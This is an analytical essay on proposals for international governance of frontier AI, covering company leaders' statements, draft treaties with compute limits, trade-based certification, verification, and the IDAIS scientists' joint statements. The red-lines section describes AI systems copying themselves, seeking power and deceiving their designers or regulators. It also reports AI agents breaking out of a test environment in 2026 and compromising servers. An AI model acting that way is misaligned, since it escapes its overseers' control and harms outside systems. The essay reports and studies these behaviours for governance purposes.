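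Japan had good reason to accept inspection in 1959, because it wanted the uranium. Belfield proposes using chips as a similar incentive. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This could work well with countries that depend on imports, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

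### From a world agency to a lead for democracies

Altman gave the agency much less prominence in an article for the Washington Post in July 2024. He presented the future as a choice between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments, and called for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries. He still wanted to talk to China about safety. He mentioned an agency like the IAEA as only one possible model, alongside a network of national safety institutes and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

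Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not make as strong a request as OpenAI did. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement and joined a proposal for an international scientific panel. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he recommended that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition.

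Amodei compared his proposed coalition to "Atoms for Peace", but Eisenhower had wanted an agency that included the Soviet Union. The IAEA also offered technology in return for inspection, whereas Amodei's coalition would offer it in return for political support. He hoped that rivals would eventually see that they could not win and join the coalition. They might equally conclude that they had to catch up, and it is hard to see why China would admit inspectors on behalf of a coalition that aimed to stay ahead of it.

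By May 2025 Altman was asking for less regulation in the United States too. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the Senate the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The article contrasted this with his support for a licensing agency two years earlier.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In 2026 it again became acceptable for heads of AI companies to discuss slowing down. Employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay was a change from Amodei's position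 in 2024, when he had wanted democracies to speed up, more than a return to 2023.

On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A week earlier, Koh and Walton (2026) had argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings required urgent international legal efforts.

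The American government chose something much weaker than an international agency. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, through internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. All six companies are American, and the measures do not apply to developers in other countries. The accord most resembles the preliminary step in OpenAI's 2023 text, in which companies would voluntarily begin doing what an international agency might later require.

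In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways to develop superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*: under an agency like the IAEA, in a joint organisation of the leading laboratories, or in one company so powerful that it could, as he put it, melt everyone else's chips. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* adds that he called the last "terrible" and seemed to favour the agency. But The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) noted that he also said OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors. These are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, though they fit what he was saying in public.

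Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up their own standards body. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) said it would probably start around the end of the year and reported that the companies disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others. Anthropic also promised a policy on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027. According to the Russian edition of Inc., Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed this kind of regulation because they thought it would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

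On 30 November Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 text, asked AI laboratories to agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each further step. This is close to the yearly limit proposed in 2023, and better in one respect, because a yearly limit lets development continue even if safety research has made no progress. Altman has largely returned to the aims of 2023. But somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an international authority with the power to inspect, while by late 2026 the companies had so far agreed only to evaluators and auditors they admit voluntarily.

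## The treaty letter of October 2023 and the draft treaties

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed inspections above a threshold of capability or computing power, but did not say where the threshold should be. By the autumn, campaigners were drafting treaties that specified numerical thresholds. On 30 October, two days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, some campaigners published an open letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

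### The letter before Bletchley

Tolga Bilge, a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the project. He was also a "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predicting events. The press release on PRWeb (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark among the signatories, together with Gary Marcus, who had proposed an international agency in April, and Bart Selman, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese specialist in AI governance, also signed. The list includes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board, but no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

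The signatories wanted a treaty with four main components:

- global limits on the computation used to train any one model, which governments would lower as algorithms improved
- a "CERN for AI safety", in which countries would pool money and expertise
- a commission to monitor compliance, with a role like the IAEA's
- access to safe models over the internet, so that countries would have less reason to race to build their own

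They also asked governments to set up a working group at Bletchley to develop a blueprint.

The signatories had somewhat different aims. In his accompanying statement, Bengio said that companies building systems beyond some level of computation should have to show that they are safe, which a licensing system could achieve without any fixed limit. Marcus wrote that no letter was perfect and that he had been calling for a CERN for AI since 2017. He argued then that AI research was stuck and needed a large public laboratory to make progress, which is nearly the opposite of the letter's purpose. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear treaties, thought the proposal practical and wrote that "we only lack the political will".

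Governments did not set up the working group. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to meet again.

Before the Bletchley summit, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his colleague Akash Wasil published a scale for judging it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) rates a summit "adequate" if it acknowledges the risk of extinction and agrees in principle to limit the scaling up of AI, and "excellent" if it agrees on concrete limits. By this standard Bletchley was "insufficient". Miotti and Wasil also hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but none did.

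### What CERN does, and what a dangerous product would change

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, when none of them could easily afford alone to build particle accelerators to match the American ones. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. They share the machines, and thousands of physicists employed by universities elsewhere visit to use them. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

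The members lose little through this openness, because a measurement of the Higgs boson has no military use and no company can sell it. A laboratory for advanced AI would produce things that both armies and companies want, so it would have to keep many of them secret. Admitting thousands of visitors would also be harder, since any of them might copy a model.

An AI laboratory meant to end a race would fail if companies could go on racing outside it, so governments would have to forbid the same work everywhere else. CERN needs no such ban, and other countries may build a larger collider if they can pay for it.

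Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, had already proposed this combination in April 2023, in a Financial Times article about "God-like AI". He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility where experts would work on the most powerful systems, and governments would outlaw all other attempts to build them. He cited CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from research and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation. CERN is a good precedent for those two features, but not for secrecy or a legal monopoly. Two months later, the British government made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce.

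*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the most detailed version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train models using more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. They would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. If they couldn't prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

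Working at the consortium would be very different from working at CERN. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and scientists would know only their own part of the project. They would agree not to do similar work after leaving, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

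They cited the Manhattan Project as evidence that even 130,000 people can keep a secret. This is a poor example because, although the project hid its purpose from the public, Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A consortium that recruited from all its member states would presumably find it harder to keep spies out.

Even safety research might have to stay secret. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which would be easier to control, a company could use the method to make a large model far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They admitted that centralising safety research might slow it down, and considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Members would receive finished results, starting with those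 from specialised systems for medicine and science, which can do good without MAGIC sharing a powerful general model.

A more basic objection to exempting one laboratory is that putting an international organisation in charge of a training run does not make it safe if nobody can tell whether it is safe. Supporters can reply that MAGIC would have no competitors and so could wait. This is true as long as its member governments are patient, but some might press for results once they had paid for the laboratory and closed their own companies' research.

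### The drafts compared

A 2025 review by Scholefield and colleagues is the fullest comparison of the proposals. It found that most of them use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply, but that the level varies. The review gives 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP as Miotti and Wasil's threshold for regulation, which readers could mistake for the point at which development must stop. In the treaty itself, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), developers above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP must follow safety regulations, and the ban begins at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher.

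The table applies each draft to two models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Draft | Limits in FLOP | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | Regulation above 10<sup>21</sup>, ban above 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban (20 times the limit) | Ban (500 times the limit) |
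| Bilge's treaty, 2023 | Joint laboratory only above 10<sup>23</sup>, ban above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Joint laboratory only | Ban (20 times the limit) |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Licence above 10<sup>24</sup> | Licence | Licence |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Consortium only above 10<sup>24</sup> | Consortium only | Consortium only |
| PauseAI, 2024 | No training above 10<sup>25</sup> without a guarantee of safety | Guarantee needed (twice the limit) | Guarantee needed (50 times the limit) |
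| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Licences based on computation, plus bans on certain abilities | Computation alone does not decide | Computation alone does not decide |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>, ban above 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban (20 times the limit) | Ban (500 times the limit) |

Under every draft with a numerical limit, OpenAI would have needed permission to train GPT-4 or could not have trained it at all. Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* is the strictest for companies, because it reserves all training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times that much. The laboratory could have trained GPT-4 if Epoch's estimate of the compute used is right, but if the true figure were more than a quarter higher, GPT-4 would fall under the treaty's complete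 ban.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 itself took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, so it meets this definition. Setting the limit slightly below an existing model may be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't match the group's stated aim of pausing only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

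The drafts also differ on existing models, which matters more to ordinary users. Miotti's treaty would have states prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above the limit as well as their development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from its customers. People could keep using current AI under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Governments would find the MIRI version much easier to explain to voters.

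Miotti and Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) with two others. Its first aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It combines limits on computation with bans on particular abilities, such as AI systems improving other AI systems. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, which Scholefield and colleagues discuss, uses levels of risk instead of fixed numbers. It would send development to an international laboratory above a "tolerable" level and prohibit it above an "unacceptable" one. Risk levels fit the purpose of a treaty better than limits on computation do, but parties could argue indefinitely about which level a model had reached.

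Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, which would let development continue under certain conditions. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during training, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found its risk unacceptable. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

### What a developer would have to prove

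Many drafts would allow a developer to continue if a model passes safety tests. Miotti and Wasil objected to the way companies were already using such tests. In 2023 Anthropic introduced a "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary promise to add safeguards as tests showed its models becoming more dangerous. Under such a policy, a company in effect treats a model as safe until somebody finds a dangerous ability. Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to give positive evidence of safety before training, as builders of nuclear reactors must.

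But they conceded that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor's pump will fail, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. Rewording a question can considerably change a model's test result. Britain's AI Safety Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Requiring proof of safety would therefore work much like a ban for now, even if it is called a licence in the treaty. This applies to PauseAI's proposal, under which governments would allow more powerful systems only if their developers could guarantee safety.

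Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails to answer questions about biology is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that answers them correctly is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests designing tests whose results would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people do the necessary laboratory work. Such a trial takes months, but it would give governments a much better reason to stop a company than a high exam score would.

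### How far the limit would have to fall

Suppose that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the computation needed the year before. A model that used to take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year and about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or one twenty-seventh of the original amount, after three. The limit would have to fall just as far to keep excluding the same models. Over the same three years, PauseAI's limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, close to the amount used for GPT-3.

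If governments left the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, then after three years a developer could do within that limit what had once taken 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than GPT-4's total, so a limit chosen to keep developers well below GPT-4 would stop working in less than three years.

Most of the drafts allow the compute limit to be changed, but some make it easier than others. The parties to Miotti's treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but the treaty has no voting rule for these meetings. It gives the power to adjust the limit to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers who study compute thresholds, think governments may need to revise them every couple of months. Few international bodies work at that speed, and each reduction would make some company's current plans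 illegal.

MIRI also proposes slowing algorithmic progress. Article VIII of its draft treaty, in the version on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts research into more efficient ways of training or using AI. It also restricts methods for spreading a training run over many places or running it on ordinary consumer hardware. PauseAI would consider limiting the publication of such methods, and compares this to existing bans on illegal pornography.

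MIRI's proposed limit on chips helps explain such drastic measures. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic training speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, they would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is slow enough to be fairly safe. But once algorithms had improved 27-fold, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. The permitted number of chips would then have to fall too, until inspectors were looking for machines that a small business or university department might own.

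Restricting research also has serious drawbacks. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's work, but to enforce a research ban they would have to find out what scientists are thinking about and discussing. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for this. A better algorithm may need only a few pages of mathematics and a modest experiment, and the same idea may improve both a hospital's software and a frontier model. The research ban is the least convincing part of MIRI's plan, but the limit on computation would not last long without it.

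The wording of a limit can also undermine it. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which are relatively precise, but developers train large models mostly with faster 16-bit or 8-bit operations. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of that computation. A one-sentence change could fix this, but it is harder to decide whether to count post-training, the further training that makes a finished model better at reasoning or following instructions. MIRI's *Summary* gives post-training a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training in general.

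### Certification and trade

A treaty has little effect on a country that does not sign it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested using trade to get such countries to join. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to adopt rules that meet international standards and enforce them on its developers. One such rule would require a licence to train a model above the threshold, and cloud companies could refuse to serve developers without one.

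Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few large economies could start the organisation and agree to refuse imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. If the United States, the European Union and Japan started it, a carmaker in an uncertified country could no longer sell them cars with AI in the driving software, and local data centres would struggle to buy chips. Companies in that country would then ask their government to join.

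Sanctions often weaken because each country would like others to bear the cost. A government may support them in public while letting its own firms carry on trading. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) proposes to solve this by making the trade restrictions a condition of the certificate. A member that went on buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Members could therefore avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

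This is the drafts' best answer to why a reluctant state would join, and it has some evidence behind it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance and treaties with means of enforcement had done better.

However, customs officers cannot see whether a manufacturer used AI to design a chair or schedule its deliveries. A rule covering every such use would affect nearly all trade, while one limited to products that contain AI would miss much of the technology's value. The founders would also need to be large enough for exclusion to harm non-members. Refusing a wide range of Chinese goods would hurt the countries doing it, and China might respond by forming its own trading group.

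The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This makes agreement easier, and Harack argues that companies were leading AI development anyway and that arms control is slow. But a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no company would be allowed to train. Miotti's treaty and the one that Scholefield and colleagues propose both cover military systems, which makes them safer in theory but much harder to persuade defence ministries to accept.

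### The dispute over measuring danger by computation

Critics say compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has pointed out that the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern with no scientific law behind it. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly if one has better data. A model can also improve after training if its developer lets it run longer on each answer. A small model trained only on biological data might be more dangerous in one respect than a large chatbot.

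The usual reply is that nothing else is as easy to measure. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much computation it will take, but they discover many of the model's abilities only afterwards. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard measure of training data quality, and that a model's design is hard to express as a number. The number of parameters is easy to state but harder for outsiders to monitor than computation. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend computation as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

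This reply supports some of the drafts much better than others. If crossing a threshold leads only to an examination, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money. Scholefield and colleagues use the threshold in this way, and existing laws broadly do the same. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the American reporting rule of 2023 started at 10<sup>26</sup>. Miotti's and MIRI's drafts set the threshold ten to a hundred times lower and would ban every model above it, including harmless ones. They would also let developers build a dangerous model well below it without permission.

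Those who want a ban can say that their caution is deliberate. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a catastrophe, and Scher and colleagues argue that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. This is reasonable if one shares their estimate of the danger, but it does not justify any particular number. Miotti and Wasil support their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by observing that it is "around the size of ChatGPT", that AI already matched people on some examinations, and that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons to stop soon, but they would support 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> about equally well. MIRI acknowledges the problem in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website as *Article VIII*, where it calls its figures "best-guess numbers" that make the text more concrete.

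The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was also proposed after some models had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their developers have published the weights of both, so people around the world already have copies of models that a company could not legally train under the agreement.

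### Could anyone check?

Researchers have suggested many ways to find a forbidden training run. Chipmakers could report whom they sell to, and cloud companies could report how much computation each customer uses. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, electricity companies know where the power goes, and customs and bank records show the movement of equipment. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible, followed by remote sensing and then inspections. They rank monitoring devices built into chips last, because these need more research and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

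The easiest verification methods give the least information. A satellite can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a model. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers have developed monitoring devices that an owner cannot tamper with.

Hausenloy and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that a government would need no new monitoring at home because cloud companies already track how much computation their customers use. This works for developers that rent chips but not for those with their own data centres, because they would be reporting on themselves. xAI, for example, trained Grok 4 on its own machines in Memphis.

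Miotti's treaty has the weakest verification system. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about admitting independent investigators. The treaty would come into force 60 days after just two states had ratified it, long before the agency meant to enforce it existed. The parties would have accepted one of the strictest limits in any of the drafts with almost no means of checking on each other. A party could also leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the discovery that a rival was about to build superintelligence would surely be grounds for doing so.

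Verification is nevertheless more practical for frontier training than for autonomous weapons, where the forbidden item may be a piece of software. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, and Heim has estimated that perhaps 30 organisations could assemble enough chips for a frontier model in 2023. An agreement to prevent runs of that size could be verified with fairly ordinary methods. Lower limits are harder to verify, and MIRI's limit is 500 times below the scale of Grok 4.

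### Would the United States and China sign?

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have the most to lose from such a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets. They also admit that it could help authoritarian governments, though they think the current race helps those governments more. In return, both countries would gain protection from a danger, though their own experts disagree about how large it is.

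Neither the United States nor China has much reason to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with an Executive Council of the two governments, which would add other members later and use sanctions or, if necessary, more forceful means to stop development elsewhere. Article IV of the website version would let two thirds of the council authorise exceptions to the limits on training. While the council had only two members, each could veto an exception.

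This is more realistic about power than PauseAI's demand for a treaty signed by every UN member, but it is less fair, because more than 190 governments would be bound by limits that only two of them could change. Bilge's letter had promised the benefits of AI to everyone. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be open to all countries from the start, partly because governments are more likely to respect a ban they helped to write.

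Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, lists Bilge's AITreaty.org among the organisations that later joined his campaign. No government has adopted any of the drafts. Supporters of a treaty reply that political will can appear suddenly and that governments will then need a text. Scholefield and colleagues think that people may respond only to actual harm, and want companies to start reporting incidents now so that the evidence is available. These are fair reasons to draft early, but waiting for an accident is risky if the first serious one is too large to recover from. Enforcement will also get harder as more people own suitable chips and training needs fewer of them, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A treaty that would work if governments signed it today might be impossible to enforce by the time they are frightened enough to want it.

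## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023, senior scientists from the United States and China began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that each end in a joint statement. They had held five by April 2026. A treaty limiting frontier AI would need both countries, and in 2023 it was far from clear that their experts could agree even on what to ask for. The statements are not binding, but they are a good guide to the rules that researchers in both countries would accept.

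### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

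The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Judging by their affiliations, six worked in the United States, four in China, four in Britain, three in Canada, one in Switzerland and one for the OECD.

Most of their requests concerned domestic law. The signatories wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, including copies and modified versions of open models. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Internationally, they asked only for a "coordination process", which they did not describe.

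The signatories made a new proposal that if an AI system crossed a red line, its operators would have to terminate it and every copy immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure this was possible. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model, so the rule would in practice forbid publishing the weights of any system that might later cross a line. The signatories did not draw this conclusion or say where the lines should be.

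### The five red lines of Beijing

Chinese and Western scientists signed another joint statement at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The four founders of the dialogues signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton signed for the first time. IDAIS lists about two dozen signatories, slightly more than half of them from China and the others from Canada, the United States, Britain and Singapore. The Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nobody from a leading Western AI company signed.

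IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions. The signatories wanted researchers to develop tests before any system came close to crossing a red line, but did not propose any. The checks in the table are therefore only examples of possible tests.

| No AI system should | How a tester could look for a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
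| Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Put the model in a closed network and see whether it can install a working copy of itself, or build a better model unaided | Developers already use AI to help build its successors, so human help can shrink gradually |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Search its records for accounts, money or permissions that its task did not require | "Unduly" has no definition |
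| Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Compare how well people do related but harmless work with and without the model | Such trials are slow, and harmless work is an imperfect substitute |
| Be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Let it attack copies of real computer systems, and investigate real incidents | Somebody has to estimate the loss |
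| Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | Compare its behaviour when it has signs that someone is testing it and when it has none | A system that deceives people well enough would pass |

Testers can look for breaches of the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception before a company releases a model, because those lines are worded to forbid an ability. The line on power seeking forbids an action, so people might discover a breach only after it had happened. Deception matters most, because a system that can hide its abilities makes the results of all the other tests unreliable.

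The line on cyberattacks became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, acting without human direction, broke out of a test environment and compromised servers at the AI platform Hugging Face. Whether they crossed the line depends on whether the damage was serious, and the Beijing signatories gave no figure for that. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If that model had crossed a red line, the Ditchley Park rule would have required OpenAI to withdraw it from all its customers.

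For enforcement, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The proposal closely resembles the certification scheme that Robert Trager, one of the signatories, had published with colleagues the year before. As in the Ditchley Park statement, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

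### Three proposals from Venice

The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held the third dialogue in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. IDAIS lists just over 30 signatories to the statement. About a dozen were from China, and the others came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. The signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic; and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

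IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes AI safety as a public good, the economic term for something that benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. Countries tend to spend too little on public goods because each can wait for the others to pay. The term fits safety research fairly well, since Americans would benefit if a Chinese laboratory found a reliable way to keep AI under control.

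The Ditchley Park signatories had already called AI safety a public good. In Venice, they asked states on that basis to cooperate on safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Safety and capabilities are not always easy to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful to an army.

The signatories then made three proposals, the first of which was for emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. This body would ensure that every country registered its advanced models, required developers to disclose information about them, and set tripwires, or warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The authorities would also report incidents and prepare a global contingency plan. If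 a model began copying itself between data centres in several countries, for example, officials would already know whom to call and who had the power to disconnect the machines. This was a useful addition because Maas and Villalobos had found few proposals for emergency response in their 2023 review.

Under the safety assurance framework, governments would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Weaker models would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the model's design was safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut the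 model down if someone used it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

This framework has an advantage over treaties with compute limits because it would tie a developer's obligations to what a model can do. But the signatories conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Nobody can yet produce the safety case they proposed, so strict enforcement would amount to a ban on models above the threshold. The proofs of safety in the draft treaties have the same drawback.

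The third proposal was independent research on safety and verification. Governments and philanthropists would pay into international funds, and researchers would develop ways for a state to check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets. States might later use the same methods to check each other. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into chips.

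This is the easiest of the three to start, because governments can pay for research on verification before they agree on what to verify. Two versions of the statement differ on how much they should pay. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, prints a version in which the funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending, while the version in the policy database AGORA has only "a significant fraction".

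In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. This is the strongest request in any of the dialogues, although they left governments to decide which models the regime would cover and who would enforce it.

### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

The Beijing signatories recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe by working together during the Cold War. Gardels likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons.

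The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in July 1955 and that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. They warned that a nuclear war might end the human race and called on scientists to meet regardless of their politics. Twenty-two scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Seven were American, three were Soviet, and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, came from China. They attended as individuals and met in private, so they could discuss ideas that diplomats could not yet raise officially.

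Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing five agreements: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Historians generally give them a more modest role, as one of several channels through which arms control arguments reached the American and Soviet governments.

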